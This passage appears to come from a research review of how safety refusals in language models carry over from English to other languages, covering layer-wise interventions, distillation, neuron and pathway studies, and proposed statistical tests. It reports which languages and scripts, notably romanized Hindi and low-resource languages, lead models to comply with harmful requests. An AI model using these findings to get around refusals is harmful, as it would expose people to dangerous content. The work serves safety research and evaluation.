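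The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, unsafe answers fell from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew. In Llama-3.2-3B, they fell from 110 to 65 in Bengali but rose from 39 to 46 in Hebrew.

Unsafe answers fell in English too, from 61 to 14 in Qwen2.5-3B. Giving other languages the English pattern can't explain this drop, because English requests already produce that pattern. The edit may work partly by making the model refuse more in general. Liang and colleagues checked for side effects with math and exam questions, which wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound risky.

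They also varied how they chose the neurons, which harmless examples they used and how many independent directions the edit could have. Four directions worked about as well as 512, so the correction seems to be simple. They didn't compare layers, so their results can't show that one depth is better than another. Studies that train only the internal pathways shared between languages, such as *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), have the same limitation unless they compare equally large sets of weights at different depths.

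### Training without choosing a layer

Some of the largest improvements come from methods that train on the model's outputs without targeting a particular depth. Zhang and colleagues built their training data from 50 harmful English prompts. They added an instruction to answer in one of ten languages and paired each prompt with a standard refusal in that language. For Swahili, for example, the training data included refusals but no harmful prompts.

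Training on English prompts with translated refusals reduced compliance in the three low-resource languages from 25.1% to 0.11% in Llama-3-8B and from 29.7% to 0.95% in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Translating the prompts as well worked slightly less well, leaving compliance at 2.01% and 4.02%. It also did much more damage to Llama-3-8B's general ability, reducing accuracy on a multilingual exam from 47.0% to 25.2%, while training on English prompts reduced it to 44.2%.

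Refusals learned from English prompts transfer to prompts in other languages. Zhang and colleagues say this happens because English prompts activate the model's English safety knowledge. They support the claim with what they call a logit-lens analysis, but it looks only at the 40 most likely next tokens in Llama-3-8B's output, not at any middle layer. For languages such as Swahili and Javanese, English refusal words appeared among those tokens about four times as often after an English prompt as after a translated one, even though the prompt asked for an answer in the other language.

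This shows that English refusals compete for the first word of an answer, but not that the network has an English stage in its middle layers. English words are also less surprising when the prompt is in English. Running the same analysis on harmless prompts would help separate safety knowledge from a general bias toward English.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use the model as its own teacher. The student sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also sees the request in English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's at every token:

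$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big(p_S(\cdot \mid x_L,\, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x_L,\, x_{\text{EN}},\, c,\, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x_L$ and $x_{\text{EN}}$ are the two versions of the request, $c$ is the instruction, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The full method also gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. These tokens tend to be the words of a refusal.

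Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Swahili wasn't among them, but Llama-3-8B's failure rate on MultiJail in Swahili still fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Averaged over ten languages, failures fell from 21.2% to 2.0% when the teacher had both the English request and the instruction, compared with 7.0% when it had only the request and 8.0% when it had only the instruction.

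Qwen3-8B improved much less in Swahili, where its failure rate fell from 94.9% to 63.8% in the better of two versions. Qin and colleagues count invalid answers as failures, and these made up 57.1 of the 63.8 percentage points. The model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a usable answer in Swahili. Better harm recognition wouldn't fix this difficulty in producing the language. The same difficulty may also explain why Shin and Hwang's judges disagreed about the model.

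The teacher uses English as a pivot in plain text, but training constrains only the student's outputs, so the student doesn't have to pivot through English internally. The teacher's pivot doesn't have to be English either. Qwen3-8B's average failure rate fell from 21.7% to 10.0% with English as the pivot and to 11.8% with Chinese. Qwen3 was trained on a lot of Chinese, so this fits the idea that any language the model is very proficient in can supply the safety behavior.

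### Comparisons that vary only the depth

Most of these studies compare one complete method with another. A few experiments change only the layer and keep the data and method fixed. All of them include Llama-3.1-8B except the steering test in Sarvam-30B, where the effect dropped after layer 10.

Yang and colleagues tested LASA's classifier at two earlier layers and two later ones. Compliance was lowest with the classifier at the bottleneck, layer 14, and rose in both directions. At the final layer it reached 8.0%, compared with 4.4% for KTO with no classifier. A plausible reason is that Swahili states are far from English, Chinese and Korean ones by then, so the classifier makes errors, and the model has learned to rely on its output. These results are good evidence that harm is easiest to detect across languages in the middle layers. They don't show where the model's own refusals come from,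 because the experiment changes only the input to an added classifier.

Aziz and colleagues tested the models' own refusal mechanism by removing the shared harm direction at one layer at a time. Removing it in the middle layers almost stopped Qwen2.5-7B from refusing harmful requests in high-resource languages, and brought the refusal rate below 15% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The models refused much more often when it was removed at other layers. Removal was most effective at layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, each four layers before the semantic bottleneck, where languages are most alike. Refusals may therefore depend on the harm signal slightly before that point.

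Shin and Hwang varied the boundaries of the fixed swapping scheme in Llama-3.1-8B. These are the shares of unsafe answers in Bengali, according to Qwen3Guard:

| Bottom layers from the Bengali model | Top 2 layers also from it | Top 4 | Top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.4% | 17.8% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 22.9% | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 28.9% | 25.7% | 30.2% |

The safety Bengali gains from English safety training seems to depend partly on the layers just before the bottleneck and hardly at all on those near the output. Removing the English safety weights from layers 7 to 10 raises the average from about 19% to 28%, while removing them from four layers near the output changes it by less than half a percentage point. The experiment covers only one language, and it can't show how much layers 11 to 26 contribute because they always came from the safety model.

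Together, these results put the useful depth for Llama-3.1-8B at about layers 7 to 14. This is compatible with the late features that Upadhyaya and Sikdar found, because those features may only reflect a decision made in earlier layers.

Safety methods should work better at the middle layers whether the concepts there are biased toward English or language-neutral. To distinguish these explanations, one could train one version of LASA's classifier at layer 14 on English alone and another on the same number of examples in Thai alone, then test both on Swahili. The English-trained classifier should be clearly more accurate if the concept space is biased toward English, and about as accurate as the Thai-trained one if the concepts are language-neutral.

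## Does routing through English predict which languages inherit refusals?

The English-pivot hypothesis predicts that a model will refuse more reliably in languages whose middle-layer states are closer to English. No published study appears to have correlated a logit-lens measure of English routing with refusal rates, but researchers have tried several related predictors. Their results show what a proper test would need.

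### What a good predictor has to do

The quantity to predict is the refusal gap, which is a model's compliance rate in a language minus its compliance rate in English. Gemma-2-9B's gap, calculated from rates that Wang and colleagues measured, is 56.2 percentage points in Yoruba and 1.0 in German.

Models differ in which languages make them more likely to answer harmful requests, so a predictor has to rank languages separately for each model. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Olmo-32B answered 25.8% of harmful requests in Albanian and 7.8% in Amharic, while Llama-70B answered 4.0% in Albanian and 9.6% in Amharic. A fixed property of the languages, such as their similarity to English, can't explain both orders, but a measurement of each model's internal states might.

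Some models show little difference in safety between languages, so there is little for English routing to predict. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores in all four languages it tests, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, scores 0.65 in English and averages 0.53 across all four, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three. Four languages are too few to rule out gaps in others, even for the strongest models.

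The predictor also has to work when we control for the model's general competence in the language, the language's share of the training text, and its presence in the safety data. All three probably rise with closeness to English. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites evidence that alignment methods improve safety mainly in languages well represented in pretraining.

A partial correlation shows what remains of a relationship after accounting for a third variable. With $x$ for English routing, $y$ for refusal and $z$ for competence, it is

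$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose that, across languages, routing through English and refusal correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with the model's competence in the language at 0.8. Controlling for competence, the partial correlation between routing and refusal is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36 ≈ 0.17, so routing would add little to a prediction based on competence alone.

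### Neurons and pathways shared with English

One candidate is the overlap between the components a model uses for safety in English and in another language. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for such overlap in the attention layers. For each language, they found the neurons that most influence the model on harmful prompts and removed those that are just as important on harmless ones. The rest are that language's safety neurons, $\text{MS}_L$, and the shared ones also appear in the English set:

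$$\text{SS}_L = \text{MS}_L \cap \text{MS}_{\text{English}}$$

They report that languages with more shared neurons have lower compliance rates, based on a handful of languages including Korean, Bengali and Nepali, but they don't give a correlation coefficient. They say the total number of safety neurons isn't linearly related to safety, but they could still have used a rank correlation, which doesn't require a linear relationship.

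Zhang, Xie and colleagues say that less safe languages have fewer safety neurons, but their overlap figures suggest the opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B, 94.8% of the neurons that matter most for harmless English prompts also matter most for harmful ones, compared with 91.0% for Bengali. If the harmful and harmless groups are equally large, as the method implies, safety neurons make up 5.2% of the harmful group in English and 9.0% in Bengali.

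*Who Bridges Safety?* instead looks at pathways, connections between safety neurons in adjacent feed-forward layers. Two neurons form a pathway if they tend to be active together specifically on harmful prompts, or if changing one noticeably changes the other. The study compares English with nine other languages and again reports lower compliance in languages whose pathways overlap more with those of English.

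Both teams tested whether the shared components matter by disabling them, with an equal number of random components as a control. The table shows the change in average compliance, in percentage points, on a translated set of harmful requests called AdvBench-x:

| Component | Model | Random | Shared with English | All safety components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | +6.3 | +36.8 |
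| Neurons | Qwen3-8B | +0.3 | +9.5 | +25.9 |
| Pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | +21.3 | +28.9 |
| Pathways | Qwen3-8B | −0.2 | +59.1 | +50.2 |

The shared components matter more than random ones. But the results don't support Zhang, Xie and colleagues' conclusion that other languages rely strictly on neurons shared with English. Disabling the shared neurons had a much smaller effect than disabling all the safety neurons, although the two averages cover slightly different languages. The remaining neurons might compensate for the loss of the shared ones, so the effects may not add up. They don't for pathways in Qwen3-8B, where disabling the shared part raised compliance more than disabling the whole set.

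The pathway study also finds that languages with more overlap lose more safety when the shared part is missing. Some of this difference arises because compliance can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by 95 points in a language that starts at 5% but by only 25 in one that starts at 75%.

### What training the shared parts achieves

Both teams then trained only the English safety components, which make up 0.5–0.7% of the model's weights. The training data contained harmful requests and refusals in English and several other languages. Average compliance on MultiJail changed as follows:

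| Trained part | Model | Before | English safety components | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 2.2% | 13.1% |
| Neurons | Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| Pathways | Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| Pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Pathways | Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 8.3% | 26.9% |

In Qwen3-8B, nearly all the improvement depended on training the right components. In Llama-3.1-8B, training random components produced 63% of the improvement in the neuron study and 85% in the pathway study, so most of the improvement there came from the training data.

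These gains mostly don't count as inheritance, because the training data included refusals in the tested languages. Both teams ran a closer test by training the same components on English data alone. In the neuron study, Llama-3.1-8B's average compliance on MultiJail fell from 31.5% to 11.0%, but Gemma-2-9B's rose from 10.9% to 23.5%. In the pathway study, Gemma-2-9B's fell from 12.3% to 3.9%, but Qwen3-8B's rose from 15.2% to 23.4%. If refusals passed reliably from English to other languages through these components, English training should have lowered compliance in all four cases.

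*Who Bridges Safety?* offers a mathematical reason why overlap isn't enough. Let $g_{\text{EN}}$ and $g_L$ be the gradients of the English and other-language safety losses with respect to the shared weights. A small training step changes the other language's loss by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_L \approx -\eta\left(g_L \cdot g_{\text{EN}} + \alpha \lVert g_L \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the weight on training data in that language. Suppose English has the gradient (3, 1) over two shared weights, Thai has (2, 1) and Nepali has (−1, 2). With English data alone, $\alpha$ is 0. The Thai product is 7, so the Thai loss falls, but the Nepali product is −1, so the Nepali loss rises slightly. The overlap is the same two weights in both cases. Adding Nepali data with $\alpha = 1$ brings the total to −1 + 5 = 4, and the Nepali loss falls too.

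In a related test on real models, safety directions on the shared pathways agreed with the English ones in every language, and the agreement was generally stronger in languages with more pretraining text. Training data could therefore explain both the agreement and the refusals.

Refusals can also transfer to a language missing from the training data. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues left Bengali out, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance in Bengali still fell from around 70% to around 14% on the two benchmarks. But the model had trained on several other languages besides English, so this result doesn't show that the refusals came from English. Neither study checks whether overlap with another language, such as Chinese, would predict refusals just as well.

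### Alignment with English predicts correct answers

The best evidence that closeness to English helps a model comes from ordinary questions. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about reading comprehension, stories and common sense. They divided the questions the model answered correctly in English into those it also got right in another language and those it got wrong.

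One measure of alignment checks whether the model matches corresponding answers across languages. Suppose a question about a cat has the endings "Meow" and "Woof". The question counts as aligned if the French text with "Miaou" is closer to the English text with "Meow" than to the one with "Woof", and the same holds for the other pairings. A stricter version also requires each translation pair to be closer together than the two endings within one language. A third measure checks whether the question is closer to its translation than to any other question.

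Questions that the model got right in both languages were more often aligned in 30 of 33 comparisons (11 combinations of language and test, with three measures each). The difference was statistically significant in 8 of them. About two would be significant by chance at the 5% level, so the result probably isn't a fluke, but the three measures aren't independent evidence because they use the same questions.

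Comparing questions within Italian, rather than comparing languages, holds the language's share of training text constant, so that share can't explain why aligned questions do better. Question difficulty still could, since a hard question might be both harder to align and harder to answer.

Researchers used activation patching on 148 reading-comprehension questions that the model got right in English and wrong in Italian, copying the English state into the Italian run. Patching at layer 14, just before the last token, corrected 68.9% of the answers. A state from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter also corrected some, but 41.2% of the answers changed only with the state from the matching question. The English state therefore supplied information about the content that the Italian run lacked.

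However, Ravisankar and colleagues note that they studied alignment only with English, and a state from a correct German run might have worked too. They also didn't test harmful requests. Understanding a harmful request better can help the model recognize the harm, but it can also help the model give a useful answer if it doesn't refuse.

### Distance from English harm representations

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) measured how close other languages' representations of harm are to those in English. They paired 385 harmful requests with harmless versions of similar length and structure, and machine-translated them to cover 18 languages. They sorted the languages into four tiers by available training data, from English and Spanish in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in Tier 4. Llama-3.1-8B's average compliance with the harmful requests rose from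 about 8% in Tier 1 to over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4.

For each language and layer, they trained classifiers to detect harm and took the subspace spanned by the classifiers' directions. They then computed the smallest angle between that subspace, $V_L$, and the English one:

$$\cos\theta_L = \max_{u \in V_{\text{EN}},\; v \in V_L} u \cdot v, \qquad \lVert u \rVert = \lVert v \rVert = 1$$

An angle of 0° means the two subspaces share a direction, and 90° means they are orthogonal. The angles were 40–65° in Tier 1 and about 85–90° in Tier 4, and they grew with each tier in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Refusals thus fail more often in languages whose harm representations are further from the English one, as the English-pivot hypothesis predicts.

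Since the tiers reflect training data, this pattern could be due to closeness to English or to the amount of text the model has seen. The large angles may also be partly noise. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, or an angle of about 89°. A classifier that learned little about harm in Guaraní would therefore produce much the same angle as one that found a real but different representation. Comparing classifiers trained on two halves of the English prompts would show how much of the angle is noise.

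The other languages' angles to English also stay roughly the same at every depth. If these languages passed through an English-like form in the middle layers, the angles should shrink there.

Ifebi and colleagues could usually detect harmful prompts from the model's internal states, even when the model didn't refuse. In Tiers 1 to 3, a random harmful prompt scored above a random harmless one at least 85% of the time. In Yoruba and Zulu, the figure approached chance in the late layers. The researchers conclude that Tier 3 prompts produce a harm signal that is too weakly aligned with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. They also conclude that the signal breaks down in the languages with the least data.

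The harm signal doesn't predict refusal consistently across models. Across languages, the harm signal at the end of the request correlated with the refusal signal at −0.79 in Aya and −0.68 in Llama, but +0.53 in Qwen. With 18 languages, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.87 to −0.31 for Llama and 0.08 to 0.80 for Qwen, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the change of sign. In Aya and Llama, languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal, the opposite of what we would expect if a stronger harm signal simply predicted more refusal.

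Swahili is an exception to the tiers. Compliance reached 96% in Qwen and 95% in Aya, far above the other Tier 3 languages, and harmful and harmless prompts were less separated in Swahili than in the rest of the tier. The separation therefore explains some of the variation in compliance that the tiers don't. But the tiers are coarse, and Swahili may simply have less training text than Turkish or Hindi.

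### The role of script

Script affects refusals independently of a language's training data. Llama-3.1-8B answered 15% of harmful requests in ordinary Hindi and 99% in Hindi written with Latin letters. Compliance was also very high for romanized Korean, Chinese and Arabic. The language and meaning stay the same in these comparisons, so a single score for "Hindi" can't predict both results. Sharing an alphabet with English evidently isn't enough to trigger the refusals seen in English.

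It isn't clear where the failure happens. Models had little trouble with the single romanized words that Saji and colleagues tested, but whole requests that were romanized automatically may be much harder to understand. Ifebi and colleagues counted every response that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so a fluent but confused reply would count as a safety failure. Asking the models to explain harmless requests in both scripts would help distinguish confusion from a failure to refuse.

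### Failures after the meaning is clear

A model can also fail after it has found the right meaning. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B on translating 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs). It used the logit lens to check whether the correct concept appeared at any intermediate layer, in any language except the source.

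They then calculated what share of the final errors came after an intermediate success. For example, if a model gets 40 of 100 words right at the output but 76 right at some intermediate layer, translation failure accounts for 36 of the 60 errors, or 60%. The share averaged 59.4% in Llama and 49.6% in Aya, and reached 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama. The measure is lenient, since one correct reading at any layer in any of dozens of languages counts as an intermediate success.

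Only 48.5% of the correct intermediate words in Llama and 30.7% in Aya were in English. Most of the rest were in other languages with plenty of training text. A measure of routing that counted only English words would therefore miss more than half of the correct ones in both models.

Intermediate accuracy also varied much less with the target language than final accuracy did. In Llama, its standard deviation across target languages was about 8 percentage points, compared with 21 to 29 for final accuracy. A correct concept in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the model can express it in Marathi, for example. Intermediate accuracy depended more on the source language than on the target language. Aya reached the right concept for only about a quarter of the Telugu words, so it often failed to interpret the input.

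These failures affect safety differently. A model that can't understand a Telugu request may miss the harm in it. If the model understands the request but can't write the language, it may produce a garbled refusal, as Qwen3-8B seems to do in Swahili. Neither problem explains why a model would give a fluent, useful answer to a harmful request. Bafna and colleagues tested only word translation, so it is still unknown whether refusals face the same barrier.

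### A calculation with five languages

Published figures allow a small test of one predictor. Wang and colleagues give both a compliance rate and a silhouette score for harmful and harmless prompts in five languages in Llama-3.1-8B. If better separation leads to more reliable refusals, the two rankings should match:

| Language | Rank by separation | Rank by low compliance | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
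| English | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| German | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Thai | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Chinese | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{5 \times 24} = 0.1$$

The mismatch comes entirely from German and from Yoruba, where the model rarely refuses despite the good separation. Leaving out Yoruba raises the correlation only to 0.4.

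The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.0 for Gemma-2-9B. Five languages are too few to show much for any of these models. They can be ordered in 120 ways, and 57 of those orders (47.5%) would give a correlation of at least 0.1. Only one order gives 1.0, so the Gemma result is less likely to be chance, but English was always likely to come first. With English fixed in first place, the other four languages would fall in the right order by chance 1 time in 24, and any of the three models could have produced that match.

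Separation also doesn't measure English routing. The retained components that Oppong and colleagues computed come closer because they compare each language directly with English, but they didn't track refusals either.

### The outcome is hard to measure

A model gives a useful harmful answer only if it doesn't refuse and is competent enough to help. If refusal and competence are independent, the share of requests that get such an answer is the competence rate times one minus the refusal rate. For a language the model barely knows, with 20% competence and 10% refusal, the share would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. For a moderately known language with 80% competence and 40% refusal, it would be 48%, and for a well-known one with 95% for both, about 5%. Harmful answers could therefore be most common in languages the model knows moderately well, even if refusals rise steadily with closeness to English.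 This might be why Olmo-32B has a lower rate of harmful answers in Amharic than in Albanian.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tries to separate these influences with a statistical model of 1.9 million responses in ten languages. The model estimates how robust each system is overall, how hard each prompt is to refuse, how difficult each language is to process, and how much extra risk a particular prompt has in a particular language. Of 61 configurations of closed models, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training text. For these 22, a predictor that assumes languages closer to English are safer would get the direction of the effect wrong.

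Models that use tools can refuse at more than one point. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models on harmful requests that involve fetching a web page. The models agreed to use the tool for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% of requests in other languages. They could still refuse after reading the page, or fail to produce a useful answer, and a single compliance rate would combine these outcomes.

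Measurements of the same model can even rank languages differently by how often it answers harmful requests. On MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge, Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered about 30% of harmful requests in Korean and at least 66% in Bengali. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports 52% in Korean and 50% in Bengali. If measurements differ this much, even a perfect predictor of the true rates would seem unreliable.

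### A decisive test

Researchers could control the safety data most cleanly by training a base model to refuse using only English examples. Any refusals it gained in other languages would then have to be inherited. Before this training, they would measure English routing on harmless text by reading the middle-layer states at the request's tokens. Because the logit lens may favor English, they should also use a measure that doesn't depend on the vocabulary, such as how often a sentence's nearest neighbor is its English translation.

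About 40 languages would be a reasonable minimum for testing whether routing through English predicts which languages inherit refusals. With three control variables, a partial correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.79 for 20 languages and 0.21 to 0.71 for 40. It would help to include several scripts, and languages that the model handles equally well but represents at different distances from English. Native speakers should check a sample of the responses and sort them into refusals, harmful answers and confused replies. Harmless versions of the same requests would show whether the model refuses too much.

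Researchers could then repeat the comparison within each language, as Ravisankar and colleagues did for ordinary questions. For request $i$ in language $L$, a suitable model is

$$\log\frac{p_{iL}}{1-p_{iL}} = a_i + b_L + \beta E_{iL} + \gamma C_{iL}$$

$p_{iL}$ is the probability that the model refuses request $i$ in language $L$, $E_{iL}$ is how English-like the request's middle-layer state is, and $C_{iL}$ is how well the model understands the request. $a_i$ accounts for some requests being easier to refuse than others, and $b_L$ accounts for everything that is constant within a language, including its share of the training data. If $\beta$ is clearly above zero, then among requests in the same language that the model understands equally well, those with more English-like states are more likely to be refused.

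To find out whether English itself matters, the researchers could train a second copy of the base model on the same refusals in Thai. The possible explanations make different predictions about which languages will inherit refusals from each copy:

| Explanation | After English training | After Thai training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety attaches to an English-like form | those closest to English | those closest to English |
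| Refusals spread to similar languages | those closest to English | those closest to Thai |
| Safety attaches to language-neutral concepts | those the model understands best | those the model understands best |

Patching could then test the cause. Researchers would take Yoruba requests that the model answers and replace their middle-layer states with those from English, German or Hindi versions that it refuses. As a control, they would also patch in states from unrelated refused requests, to check whether patching merely copies in a refusal. If the matching English states produce refusals more often than the German and Hindi ones, English has a special role. If all three work equally well, the Yoruba states lacked the shared meaning, and English is one of several languages that can supply it.
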